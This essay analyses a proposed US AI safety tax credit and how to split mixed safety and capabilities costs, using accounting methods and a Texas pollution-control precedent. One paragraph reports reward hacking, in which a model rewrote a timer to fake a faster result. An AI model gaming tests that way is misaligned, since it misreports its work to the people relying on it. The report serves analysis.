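# Splitting the costs of mixed safety and capabilities projects for an AI safety tax credit

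## What would an AI safety tax credit pay for, and which costs are mixed?

A tax credit is subtracted from the tax a company owes, so a credit of $1m saves the company $1m. A deduction only lowers taxable income, so at the US corporate rate of 21 percent, a deduction of $1m saves $210,000. An AI safety tax credit, or safety credit, would go to AI developers that spend money on safety work, meaning research meant to reduce the harm a model may do. Capabilities work, which is research meant to make a model able to do more, would not qualify. The United States has no safety credit. Its general research credit, section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, covers both kinds of work, and companies don't have to separate the two to claim it.

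Much safety work uses the same people, chips and training runs as capabilities work. To claim a safety credit for such a mixed project, a company would first have to estimate how much of the spending went to safety. A higher estimate would benefit the company, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would often have little to compare it with.

The economic argument for the credit is that developers spend too little on safety because they keep the revenue from a more capable model while everyone else bears much of the risk. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. Advocates often cite OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team and disbanded the team within a year. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel,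 2026) puts the share the team received at 1 to 2 percent.

### The proposals and their terms

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US technology policy advocacy group, made the more specific of the two main proposals. In March 2025 the group set out to persuade Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The proposal suited the political climate because, by the same account, Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules.

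*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent credit on "qualifying investments" in eight areas: AI governance, security against attack and unauthorized access, safety (robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment with human values, transparency (including interpretability), data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. A claimant would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish its findings, redacted where security requires, and maintain a public policy for managing its models' risks. The credit would expire after ten years.

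The list is wide and includes things developers already sell. Business customers pay for data privacy and for models that don't fail on unusual inputs. The memo describes its last area as "research on effective human-AI interaction paradigms", which would cover much of the work on a chatbot's interface.

The condition about the previous year's spending has two possible readings, which produce very different credits. Suppose a developer spent $50m on qualifying research last year and spends $60m this year. If the condition is only a threshold, the developer claims 25 percent of the whole $60m, or $15m. If the credit covers only the increase, it claims 25 percent of $10m, or $2.5m. Haykel uses the first reading in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's own explainer, where an imaginary developer called Matrix spends $40m and applies the 25 percent to all of it. A threshold creates a cliff.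 A developer that spent $60m last year gets nothing if it spends $60m again, but gets $15m if it spends one dollar more. For a company near the threshold, a small change in how it splits one mixed project could decide whether it gets any credit.

The Matrix example also seems to contain a slip. Haykel describes the resulting $10m as income that Matrix may treat as exempt from tax, but the memo calls the measure a 25 percent tax credit, which is the more natural reading. Matrix earns $1,000m before tax, so it would ordinarily owe $210m. A $10m credit would cut that bill to $200m, while exempting $10m of income would cut it only to $207.9m, making the subsidy worth about 5 percent of the safety spending instead of 25. Haykel adds that for developers running at a loss, Congress could make the credit refundable or let them transfer it to other taxpayers.

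Neither the memo nor the explainer covers mixed costs. Both leave definitions to the Treasury and the IRS, which could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission. The closest thing to a check is the requirement to publish, which Haykel presents as a simple way for outsiders to judge whether the scheme promotes meaningful research. Publication may serve that purpose, but readers of a paper on a new training method learn what the researchers found and almost nothing about how much of a $200m project the company should charge to safety.

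In the *SMU Law Review*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their safety credit on the tax credit for orphan drugs, which are medicines for rare diseases. The credit is part of a larger scheme that would also give incentives to customers who buy secure AI products and recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety research. They favor the tax code because they think it can make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable. An earlier draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), was harsher and listed escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism.

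Unlike the advocacy group, Arbel addresses the splitting problem. He calls the difficulty of distinguishing safety investment from general capability development the most serious objection to such subsidies. He says the law review article contains mechanisms for attestation (formally vouching for a claim) and audit designed around this difficulty, and he doubts in any case that developers would try hard to game a modest subsidy. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the 2025 draft, it would tie the credit to verifiable spending on areas such as alignment research, adversarial testing, interpretability and training staff in secure design. It would start with broad categories and refine them as the field matures. According to a machine-generated summary of the draft on Arbel's website, claimants would also keep detailed safety documentation, and the IRS would draw on industry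 benchmarks and its experience with the research credit.

These measures mainly address whether an activity is genuine safety work or only presented as such. Narotzki notes the worry that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge this. But an auditor could agree that a project serves safety well and still not know whether to allow 10 percent of its cost or 90 percent. Neither Arbel's essay nor Narotzki's review describes a formula for setting that percentage.

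### Has anyone introduced or enacted one?

As of December 2026, no member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill for a safety credit, and no state appears to have enacted one. The reconciliation act that became law in July 2025 did not include the proposal. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) looked at a related idea, a tax incentive for passing an independent security audit. It reported, in the background to a forecasting question, that no US legislation for such an incentive had got beyond the proposal stage.

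The big AI package in the House of Representatives took a different approach. It covers research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programs and safety rules for the largest models, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. None of its bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists no tax credit among the bills on frontier model safety. The closest proposals fund something else or use a different mechanism. The bill in BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) would create a 30 percent credit, up to $2,500 per employee per year, for teaching workers about AI. H.R. 6402 would support research on safer models with grants, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development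 Through SAFE AI Research Grants*.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the credit's first sponsor, has been asking for other measures. Its August blueprint would hold developers to minimum federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, it and many other groups requested binding standards and mandatory independent audits, and did not mention a tax credit (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). These requests don't rule out a credit, but they complicate its design, because if Congress makes some safety work compulsory, a credit for the same work would partly pay developers to obey the law.

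### How the ordinary research credit works

Any safety credit would sit alongside section 41, the ordinary research credit that Congress created in 1981, and would probably borrow from it. Research qualifies under section 41 if it relies on engineering, computer science or the natural sciences, aims at a new or improved product, process or piece of software, and uses experiments to resolve something the company does not yet know. The statute excludes research in the social sciences, studies of management technique, routine data collection, routine testing for quality control and research done abroad. Those exclusions would probably rule out much of what the 2025 memo calls AI governance, the "development of oversight frameworks and risk management practices". The proposed safety credit therefore reaches beyond section 41 in places, rather than only raising the rate for some of the research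 it already covers.

Not every cost of a qualifying project counts. The statute admits four kinds, which it calls qualified research expenses:

- the taxable wages of employees who carry out the research, directly supervise it or directly support it;
- supplies, meaning tangible goods that the research uses up, but not land or equipment that depreciates;
- payments to another company for the use of computers in the research, which is how rented cloud computing gets in;
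- in most cases 65 percent of what the company pays outside contractors to do research for it.

Office rent, general administration and equipment depreciation do not qualify. The exclusion of depreciation matters a great deal for AI developers, because a company that rents processors can count the rent, while a company that buys them can count neither the price nor the yearly depreciation. The 2025 memo refers only to "investments", so whoever drafts a safety credit would have to decide whether to copy this rule.

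The credit rewards growth in research. Under the method known as the alternative simplified credit, a company takes its qualified research expenses for the year, subtracts half of its average over the previous three years, and claims 14 percent of the remainder:

credit = 14% × (this year's expenses − ½ × average of the previous three years)

A company with $100m of expenses this year and an average of $80m before it would claim 14 percent of $60m, or $8.4m. It must then either give up an equal amount of its research deduction or accept a somewhat smaller credit. (An older method pays 20 percent of the excess over a base that depends on the company's past sales.)

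Under this formula, an extra dollar of research earns 14 cents in the year the company spends it. But it also raises the average for each of the next three years, which reduces later credits by about 7 cents in total, so its lasting value is about 7 cents. A safety credit that paid 25 percent on all qualifying spending would be worth more than three times as much. Developers receive the same 7 cents whether the research serves safety or capabilities, so the present system has never required them to record the difference. The memo says only that the new credit should "complement existing R&D incentives", which leaves open whether the same dollar could earn both credits.

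### Direct, shared and joint costs

Accountants classify costs by how they relate to a particular project. A direct cost, such as the salary of a researcher who works on a single project, belongs entirely to that project.

A shared cost supports several separate projects. In AI, the usual example is the cost of running a computing cluster, including its storage, networks and maintenance engineers. A company divides a shared cost using an allocation key, a measure of use such as headcount or processor hours. People may disagree about which key is fairest, but each one measures actual use. If one project stopped running jobs on the cluster, the other projects could use its hours.

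A joint cost produces two results at once. A farmer who raises a steer pays one feed bill and gets both beef and a hide, and no record of the feeding can show how many sacks went into the hide. Similarly, when a training run makes a model both more accurate and less likely to help with a crime, every processor hour goes into the whole model, so no record can divide the hours between the two results.

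An invoice can be a direct cost of one project and still be a joint cost of safety and capabilities. Suppose a team rents $5m of computing power for a training run. The $5m is a direct cost of that team's project, because only that team ordered and used the computing power. It is also a joint cost of safety and capabilities, because the same run serves both. A developer's books are good for finding what each project costs, since managers need to know that, but the claimant of a safety credit has to split the cost between safety and capabilities.

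### Four kinds of mixed work

**Training on human feedback.** Annotators compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. One annotator may reject an answer because it explains how to make a poison, and another because the arithmetic is wrong, but both judgments go into the same reward model. The developer could divide the annotators' pay reasonably well by counting the comparisons that concern harm and charging their cost to safety. The cost of the training run that follows is harder to divide, because the run uses all the comparisons together and produces a single model that is more useful to customers and less likely to hurt anyone.

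**Fixing reward hacking.** A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the task. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which the testing organization METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model instead rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. Anthropic found similar behavior in its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models. Faking test results is a safety problem, especially when people rely on the model with little supervision. It also makes the model a worse product, since the customer wanted a faster program. An engineer who builds a test that the model cannot cheat fixes both problems at once, so a timesheet probably could not divide the hours between safety and capabilities.

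**Interpretability** is the study of which patterns inside a model stand for which ideas, and how they lead to an answer. Its safety purpose is to detect things that a model's answers do not reveal, such as deception. The same knowledge can help engineers find and fix the cause when a model fails at a task. The costs are often easier to trace than those of human feedback, because a separate team may do the work and run its own experiments. The work becomes mixed later, when a capabilities team adopts the method. A company claims the credit for the year in which it spends the money, when it may not yet know who will use the result.

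**Monitoring.** Developers run automatic checks on what users ask and what models do, to catch misuse or a model that exceeds its instructions. The logs from those checks also show where the model is slow, wrong or annoying, which product teams want to know too. Monitoring also mixes research with operations. Inventing a better detector looks like research, but running it on every conversation for a year looks more like routine quality control, which section 41 excludes. At a large company, running the detector may well cost more than inventing it.

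Tying the size of the credit to how much safer a model became, instead of to the developer's effort, would not avoid these problems because safety measurements are not good enough. Arbel points to studies that found that scores on safety benchmarks rise and fall largely with general capability, so a developer that did only capabilities work could still show progress on safety.

### A hypothetical developer

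The methods for splitting costs are easier to compare on one set of figures. Take a developer with $1,000m of research spending in a year:

| | Purpose | Staff | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | Safety only | $40m | $20m | $60m |
| Project B | Mixed post-training | $60m | $140m | $200m |
| Project C | Capabilities only | $100m | $440m | $540m |
| Shared infrastructure | Supports all three projects | | | $200m |
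| Total | | | | $1,000m |

Post-training is the work done on a model after it has learned from its main body of text. It includes training on human feedback and most fixes for reward hacking. We assume a safety credit of 25 percent on all qualifying spending, as in Haykel's example, and that the previous year's threshold has been passed. We also assume that staff and compute costs both count, whether the developer owns or rents its processors.

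Project A's $60m are direct costs of safety work and earn a credit of $15m. Project C's own $540m earn nothing. Project B's $200m are direct costs of that project, but a large part of them is joint between safety and capabilities. If the IRS accepts none of Project B as safety work, the credit stays at $15m. If it accepts all of it, the credit rises to $65m. Each additional ten percentage points of Project B's costs that the IRS accepts adds $20m of qualifying costs and $5m of credit, even if the developer's work stays the same.

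The shared infrastructure adds another $200m, part of which supports safety work. The size of that part depends on the allocation key and on how much of Project B counts as safety, because counting more of Project B as safety will tend to mean counting more of the infrastructure as safety too. An error in splitting Project B therefore carries over into the infrastructure split.

This developer spends generously on safety by the standard of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's estimate. Even so, a critic who counts Project B as capabilities work would say that, excluding infrastructure, the developer spends about twelve times as much on capabilities as on safety ($740m against $60m). The company could count Project B as safety work and say that it spends about twice as much on capabilities as on safety ($540m against $260m).

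## Is there a correct way to split a cost that serves both purposes?

The hypothetical developer can use its payroll and invoices to prove that Project B cost $200m, but it can't use them to prove how much of that paid for safety, because so much of the cost is joint. Accountants and economists have long studied this problem and have no single correct split. Their methods do rule some splits out, though, and for a subsidy there is a good argument for one figure over the others.

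The accounting scholar Arthur L. Thomas took the most skeptical position. In two studies for the American Accounting Association he concluded, as Callen (1977) summarizes them, that the cost allocations in company accounts are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no fact in the outside world could verify or refute them. His main example was depreciation. A company that buys a $10m machine and uses it for ten years has to charge part of the price to each year. It can charge $1m a year, or more at the start and less later, and nothing that happens to the machine will prove either schedule wrong. The most plausible defense, charging each year according to the revenue the machine brings in, raises the same allocation problem, because a machine earns revenue only together with workers, a building and other machines, and someone would first have to divide the revenue among them.

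An incorrigible split is one that can't be shown to be false, not just one that is hard to check. If a developer claims four million processor hours for a project that used three million, an auditor can find the error in the logs. But if the developer claims that 40 percent of a joint training run was for safety, the auditor may think the figure unreasonable but can't show that it is false, because there is no true percentage to compare it with.

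Thomas used the term "range of ambiguity" for how much a figure can vary with the choice of method. Grinyer and Kouhy's *Matching and incorrigibility* later described the problem as long-standing and unresolved, and proposed easing it by adjusting existing practice rather than replacing it. Callen's reply to Thomas drew on game theory, the mathematics of how parties with different interests compete and cooperate. Game theory limits the ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it.

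### Dividing the $200m

Much of the practical work on joint costs comes from water engineering. A single dam can hold back floods, irrigate farms and generate electricity. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built such dams, was already working on how to divide the cost of the wall among these purposes. In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) compared the main methods for water supply projects against what they called commonsense principles of equity.

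Suppose that a version of Project B with no safety aim would have cost $170m to produce an equally capable model, and that a version aimed only at safety would have cost $80m. Two separate projects would then have cost $250m, so combining them saved $50m. The methods differ only in how much of this saving they credit to safety.

The incremental cost of safety is what the project costs beyond the version without the safety aim:

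incremental cost = whole project − capabilities-only version = $200m − $170m = $30m

This treats the capabilities work as already decided and safety as an addition to it, so safety gets the whole saving.

The stand-alone cost is what the safety aim would have cost if pursued by itself, which is $80m. Here capabilities gets the whole saving.

A third method divides the project's actual cost in proportion to the two stand-alone costs:

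safety share = whole project × safety-only ÷ (safety-only + capabilities-only) = $200m × 80 ÷ 250 = $64m

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with the fact that incremental cost depends on which purpose comes first. If capabilities comes first, adding safety costs $30m. If safety comes first, it costs the full $80m, and capabilities is the addition. The Shapley value is the average of a purpose's incremental cost over every possible order. With two purposes there are two orders:

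Shapley value = ½ × ($200m − $170m) + ½ × $80m = $55m

Three purposes can be ordered in six ways, and the calculation needs seven cost figures: one for each purpose alone, one for each pair, and one for all three together. Only the figure for all three together comes from the company's books.

US dam planners developed a method called separable costs–remaining benefits. An analyst first charges each purpose its separable cost, which is another name for its incremental cost. For Project B that is $30m for safety and $120m for capabilities ($200m − $80m), leaving $50m to divide. The analyst then divides the $50m in proportion to the purposes' remaining benefits:

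remaining benefit = (the lower of benefit and stand-alone cost) − separable cost

Benefits are capped at stand-alone cost because nobody should pay more for a benefit than the cheapest alternative would cost. If both purposes are worth at least their stand-alone cost, the remaining benefits are $50m for safety ($80m − $30m) and $50m for capabilities ($170m − $120m). Because these are equal, each purpose takes half of the leftover cost. Safety's share is then $55m, the same as its Shapley value. With two purposes, this method always gives the same shares as the Shapley value when stand-alone cost sets the cap for both.

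If the developer values the safety results at only $40m, because the public gets most of the benefit, safety's remaining benefit falls to $10m. Safety is then assigned one-sixth of the leftover $50m, and its total share drops to about $38m. If the analyst instead uses the benefit to society, which may be far above $80m, the share goes back to $55m. The analyst therefore has to decide whose benefit to count, and the case for a safety credit is that the developer's benefit and the public's are very different.

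The table shows the credit on Project B under each method, at a 25 percent rate. The last column compares the credit with the $30m that the safety aim added to the project's cost.

| Method | Safety share | Percent of Project B | Credit | Credit as percent of the extra $30m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | $30m | 15% | $7.5m | 25% |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits, safety worth $40m | $38.3m | 19% | $9.6m | 32% |
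| Shapley value | $55m | 27.5% | $13.75m | 46% |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | $64m | 32% | $16m | 53% |
| Stand-alone cost | $80m | 40% | $20m | 67% |
| Half and half | $100m | 50% | $25m | 83% |
| All of it | $200m | 100% | $50m | 167% |

A half-and-half split fails a basic test of fairness because it charges $100m to safety, when a separate safety project would have cost $80m. It also charges capabilities only $100m, which is less than the $120m that the capabilities aim added. Game theorists call the set of splits that avoid both problems the core. In a project with two purposes, the core runs from a purpose's incremental cost to its stand-alone cost, which for safety is $30m to $80m here. Any figure in that range can be defended as fair, but anything above $80m would make the credit pay for capabilities work.

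If the IRS accepted all of Project B's cost as safety spending, the credit would exceed the extra cost of the safety aim by $20m. The two would be equal if the IRS accepted $120m, or 60 percent of the project. Above that, the developer would profit from adding a safety aim even if it placed no value on the result.

### Which figure should a subsidy use?

Young and colleagues judged the methods by equity because the projects they studied had several users sharing one cost. Each user wants a low share, so each has a reason to challenge the others' figures. Project B has only one payer, which bears the whole $200m however the cost is split. Only the IRS has a reason to object to a high safety share, and it knows less about the model than the developer that built it.

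The purpose is different too. Towns that share a reservoir want to know what each should fairly pay, whereas Congress would want to know what the developer would have done without the credit. Commercial developers will mostly do the capabilities work anyway, so the decision a safety credit can influence is whether to add the safety aim, which costs an extra $30m. Incremental cost is therefore the right base for a subsidy, even though it isn't necessarily the fairest split.

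If Congress wants a stronger subsidy, it could raise the rate instead of enlarging the base. A credit of 67 percent on incremental cost would also pay $20m on Project B. With a larger base, the strength of the subsidy varies from project to project for no good reason. Two mixed projects might each spend an extra $30m on safety, while a safety-only version would have cost $80m for the first and $35m for the second. A credit of 25 percent on stand-alone cost would pay $20m for the first and $8.75m for the second. It pays more where safety and capabilities overlap more, and heavy overlap often means that the developer already had a commercial reason to do the work.

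The Shapley value also has the weakness that it depends on how many purposes the developer lists. Suppose the $50m overlap pays for work that any version of the project would need, such as preparing the model for training. With one safety purpose and one capabilities purpose, each is assigned $25m of it. If the developer lists alignment and security as two separate purposes, safety is assigned two-thirds of the $50m, and its total share rises from $55m to $63m. The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation has eight qualifying areas. A developer that listed all eight separately, against a single capabilities purpose, could raise safety's share to about $74m without changing the work. The incremental cost of safety as a whole would still be $30m.

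A more serious worry about incremental cost is that it would weaken the incentive to combine safety and capabilities work. A dedicated $80m safety project would earn a $20m credit, and the mixed one only $7.5m. After the credit, separate projects would cost $170m + $80m − $20m = $230m, and the combined project would cost $200m − $7.5m = $192.5m. The credit would therefore shrink the advantage of combining from $50m to $37.5m, which could lead developers to keep safety work separate in a close case, but not in one like this.

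An incremental cost rule also gives no credit for safety work that pays for itself. If a fix for reward hacking improves the product enough to justify the fix's whole cost, the developer would have made it anyway, so the extra cost of safety is zero. That seems right for a subsidy, even though the fix may do more for safety than anything in Project A.

Some safety measures reduce a model's performance or the developer's sales. A safer training method may produce a slightly weaker model, and a developer may lose customers if its model refuses more requests. These losses are part of what discourages safety work, but none of the methods above would count them because they never appear as research spending.

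### Proving what didn't happen

The main objection to incremental cost is practical. Nobody built the $170m version of Project B, so its cost has to be estimated, and the company that makes the estimate gains from making it low.

Incremental cost is the best base for a subsidy, but it is also the easiest to distort. It is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in the estimated cost of the capabilities-only version changes it a lot. If the developer puts that cost at $153m instead of $170m, an understatement of 10 percent, the incremental cost rises from $30m to $47m and the credit rises by more than half, from $7.5m to $11.75m. The same error raises the Shapley value from $55m to $63.5m and the proportional figure from $64m to about $69m. It does not affect stand-alone cost, but that method requires an estimate of what a safety-only project would have cost, and nobody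 built that project either.

A claimant could reduce the problem by listing the items that exist only because of the safety aim, instead of estimating the cost of a whole project that never happened. Perhaps $12m went to annotators who compared answers for harm and $8m to staff who wrote tests for dangerous behavior. Payroll records can support that $20m. Only the last $10m, for the extra computing power that the harm data required, would have to be estimated. A 10 percent error in that estimate would be $1m, compared with $17m if the claimant had estimated the whole hypothetical project.

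This works for costs that would clearly disappear along with the safety aim, but less well when the item also helped capabilities. The tests for dangerous behavior may have revealed ordinary bugs that the developer might otherwise have had to pay someone else to find. The true extra cost would then be less than the $8m on the payroll. Whether to subtract that benefit depends on what "the version without safety" means, and tax authorities have already had a long dispute over a very similar question.

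### Pollution control in Texas

The closest precedent for a mixed AI project is equipment that makes a product and also cuts pollution. If a factory adds a filter to a chimney, the filter's whole price is an environmental cost, but if it buys a new furnace that makes the same steel with fewer emissions, only part of the price is. National accounts of environmental spending use the extra-cost method for such equipment, counting only the difference between the price of the cleaner furnace and that of an ordinary one with the same output. This is the same as incremental cost, and it works only while ordinary furnaces are still on sale, because otherwise there is no ordinary price to subtract.

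Texas uses a version of this method to decide how much property tax to collect. Since 1993 it has exempted property that a company uses "wholly or partly" to control pollution, and a 2001 amendment required the state's environmental agency to separate the part that controls pollution from the part that produces goods. The agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, or TCEQ, wrote a formula for mixed equipment. The current version, in the Texas Secretary of State's *30 TAC §17.17(b)(1)*, is:

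exempt share = (capacity factor × cost of new equipment − cost of comparable equipment without pollution control − value of product) ÷ cost of new equipment

The capacity factor corrects for new equipment that also produces more than the old. If capacity doubles, the factor is one-half, and only half of the new equipment's cost enters the comparison. The value of product is the present value of anything the equipment recovers over its lifetime that the owner can sell.

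Project B fits the formula easily. With no change in capacity and no saleable product, the exempt share is ($200m − $170m) ÷ $200m, or 15 percent, which is the incremental cost as a share of the total. The last subtraction makes the test much stricter. If hospitals and banks will buy an additional $20m of the developer's services because the model is safer, the share falls to 5 percent. With $40m of additional sales it is minus 5 percent, and the developer gets nothing. This is partly reasonable, because a developer whose customers pay for safety has less need of a subsidy. But the result then depends on a sales forecast as well as on a hypothetical project.

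The Texas formula caused problems when applied to heat recovery steam generators. An ordinary gas-fired power plant burns gas in a turbine and loses much of the heat through its exhaust. These generators capture some of that heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. The plant gets more electricity from the same fuel, so it emits less pollution per unit of electricity. Both benefits come from the same captured heat, much as a single training run can make a model both safer and more useful.

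In 2007 the legislature put these generators on a list of equipment treated as at least partly for pollution control. The agency then let owners of listed equipment propose their own method for calculating the percentage, subject to its approval. Many obtained 100 percent. County appraisers, whose districts would lose the tax, appealed. In 2009 the legislature required one set of standards for everyone, which the agency took to mean that owners had to go back to the formula.

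Brazos Electric, a power cooperative, applied in April 2009 for a 100 percent exemption at one of its plants. It later used the formula to claim 60.73 percent for that plant and 74.66 percent for another. The agency's director put his own figures into the same formula and got minus 82.55 percent and minus 277.5 percent, according to Justice Lehrmann's opinion in *Brazos Electric Power Cooperative, Inc. v. Texas Commission on Environmental Quality* (Texas Supreme Court, 2019).

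The main dispute was over the cost of comparable equipment without pollution control. Brazos Electric argued that without the generator it would have needed only a $150,000 pipe to carry the exhaust to the chimney, so nearly the whole price of the generator was extra. The director argued that without the generator the plant would have had no steam, so the right comparison was a new boiler that made the same amount of steam. On that view, little or none of the generator's price was extra, because it replaced another expensive machine.

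The same choice arises in Project B. Suppose the developer removed every dataset, test and training run with a safety aim. The rest might have cost $140m, but the model would have been less capable, because some of that work also helped with capabilities. Reaching the same level of capability by other means would have brought the cost up to $170m. The project's incremental cost is therefore $60m when compared with the less capable model, as in Brazos Electric's comparison with the pipe, and $30m when compared with the equally capable one, as in the agency's comparison with the boiler. The agency's approach is better for a subsidy, because a developer that dropped its safety aim would still want a good product. A safety credit's rules would need to specify this approach, since "the cost without safety" can reasonably mean either.

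The court didn't choose between them. It held that the legislature had declared the generators to be partly for pollution control, and that "partly" cannot mean "in no part". The agency therefore had to pick a percentage above 0, and below 100 because everyone agreed that the generators also produced electricity. The court expressly gave no opinion on whether the formula was sound. Ten years after the first application, Brazos Electric still had only that range, not a specific percentage.

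### Settling the percentage by committee

The agency next asked its advisory committee for a method. TCEQ's *Tax Relief for Pollution Control Property Advisory Committee Minutes* (2019) show that even people who knew the equipment well found this hard. One member, Cyrus Reed of the Sierra Club, had trouble pricing the comparison boiler because nobody was building such boilers for power plants any more. Charles Allred, the committee's independent technical expert, asked a manufacturer for a bid and couldn't get one. He found prices for small boilers, but a large plant would have needed about 48 of them to match one generator. He didn't think that comparison, which gave about 60 percent, was fair.

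Reed also tried comparing whole power plants, with and without the generator, and got results from 14 to 46 percent, depending on his source for the costs. Another member, Daryl Attaway, returned to the reason for the exemption and asked what additional money companies are spending to meet environmental rules if they no longer build the dirtier alternative. His question applies to AI as well. Every large developer now trains its chatbots on human feedback, and a company that sold a model without it would have few customers. If the baseline is what the industry ordinarily does, much of today's mixed work has no extra cost, and a practice that earned the credit one year could stop qualifying once competitors adopt it. Using a model with no safety work as the baseline would mean that the credit pays for work developers would do anyway.

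In December 2019 the committee voted on two fixed percentages. It rejected 47 percent, which came from the comparison of whole plants, by seven votes to six, and approved 65 percent by the same margin. *Advice Regarding Future Heat Recovery Steam Generator Applications* (Adair, 2019) lists the members' affiliations. Six of the seven who supported 65 percent represented industry, including oil and gas, chemicals, manufacturing and electricity companies, and the seventh was Allred. Those who preferred 47 percent included a retired chief appraiser, a school superintendent, representatives of cities and urban counties, and Reed. Schools, cities and counties all depend on property tax. The range of ambiguity stayed wide, and the members mostly divided by who would gain or lose money.

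TCEQ's *History Page* dates the resulting rule change to January 2021, and TCEQ's *Tier I Table* (2026) now lists the generators at a fixed partial percentage. Most other mixed equipment still goes through the formula, which the agency kept when it amended its rules in January 2026 (TCEQ, *Tax Relief for Property Used for Environmental Protection*). To limit arguments about the comparison, the rules rank the evidence an owner may use. An average market price for comparable equipment comes first. If there is none, the owner uses the figure from its earlier successful application for the unit it is replacing. If that is also unavailable, the owner converts the old unit's original cost into today's dollars. The last option is an estimate of what the alternative would cost to manufacture.

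A ranking of this kind is worth copying, but an AI developer would usually have to use the lowest-ranked method, an estimate. A version of its next model without safety work has no market price, and its previous model is a poor guide because the size and cost of training runs change so much between generations. A power company can ask a boiler manufacturer for an estimate, but the developer's own engineers may be the only people able to produce one.

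### Dividing by results instead

The 65 percent came from measuring what the generators achieve rather than what they cost. Allred calculated that a plant with a generator emits 71 percent less nitrogen oxide, a cause of smog, for each unit of electricity than a plant without one. He also calculated a production benefit of 41 percent by averaging a 49 percent rise in electricity output with a 32 percent improvement in fuel efficiency. Subtracting 41 percent from 100 left 59 percent for pollution control, and the average of 71 and 59 is 65.

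He could have chosen differently at each step. Measuring production by output alone would have given 61 percent, and measuring it by fuel efficiency alone would have given 70 percent. The 71 percent comes from comparing with a fairly clean plant, which emits 5 parts per million of nitrogen oxide. Compared with a plant at 9 parts per million, the upper end of the agency's limits, the reduction was 85.5 percent in the figures before the committee in November (TCEQ, 2019). That would have made the final answer about 72 percent.

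A deeper fault is that a 71 percent cut in emissions doesn't correspond to a 71 percent share of the generator's price. Don Lee, who represented urban counties, objected that the method confused benefit with use, and asked about equipment that raised production by 200 percent. Allred replied that the generators couldn't do that. But if such equipment also improved fuel efficiency by the same 32 percent, Allred's method would average the two figures into a production benefit of 116 percent. That would leave minus 16 percent for pollution control on that side of the calculation, however clean the equipment was.

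The results of AI projects are harder to measure than smog. Suppose Project B raises a model's score by ten points on a truthfulness test and ten points on a programming test. The tests differ in scale and difficulty, so the equal gains don't mean that half of the benefit was safety. And the truthfulness score may have gone up only because the model knows more.

*Safetywashing* (2024) investigated how common that is. It compared dozens of models' scores on many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as truthfulness or resistance to misuse, with the models' general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capabilities and with the amount of computing power used in training. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

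The study covers models and tests from 2024, and both have changed a great deal since, so its correlations do not show which tests a safety credit could rely on now. A strong correlation also does not mean that an improvement is fake, since a model that makes fewer factual errors may really do less harm. But the developer would have made that improvement anyway while making the model more capable, so a credit for it would change nothing.

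*Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability gains. A tax rule could try to apply this by crediting only the part of a safety gain that capability doesn't predict. Suppose Project B raises a model's safety score by 20 points, while other developers' models usually gain 15 points with the same increase in capability. The remaining 5 points, a quarter of the gain, would count as the result of safety work. This method follows the same reasoning as incremental cost but replaces the imaginary $170m project with the trend among other models. Its advantage is that outsiders can calculate the trend from published scores, while only the developer can estimate the $170m.

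The 5 points are hard to convert into dollars. A quarter of the gain would suggest a quarter of the cost, or $50m, but the last 5 points may have cost far more or far less than the first 15. The share also depends on which models go into the trend. If a different selection predicts a gain of 12 points instead of 15, the safety share rises to 40 percent, or $80m, and the credit rises from $12.5m to $20m. And a project that spent $30m on a promising safety idea that failed would earn no credit, even though research subsidies exist partly because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work.

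Test results could still help an auditor decide whether a claim is plausible. If a developer reports an incremental safety cost of $100m year after year and its models never do better on safety than expected from their capabilities, the IRS would have a reason to ask what the money bought. But it would need cost records to decide how much of the claim to allow.

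## How would the business-component rules of the US research credit treat a mixed project?

The ordinary research credit already has rules for projects in which only some of the work qualifies. The company first looks at a whole product, and if at least 80 percent of the research on it qualifies, all of that research counts. If less than 80 percent qualifies, the company can apply the same test to a smaller part of the product. Unlike the Texas formula, these rules don't produce a percentage. Congress could copy them into a safety credit, and court cases show what a company must do in practice to meet them.

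### Component, 80 percent, shrinking back

The rules are in section 1.41-4 of the Treasury regulations, *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*. A company first identifies each business component, which is a product, process, software, technique, formula or invention that it intends to sell, lease, license or use in its own business. If it develops both a product and a new way of manufacturing it, those are two components, and the research on each has to qualify on its own.

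The company then works out how much of its research on the component is part of a process of experimentation. In this process, the company identifies something uncertain about the design or method and at least one alternative, which it evaluates by modeling, simulation or systematic trial and error.

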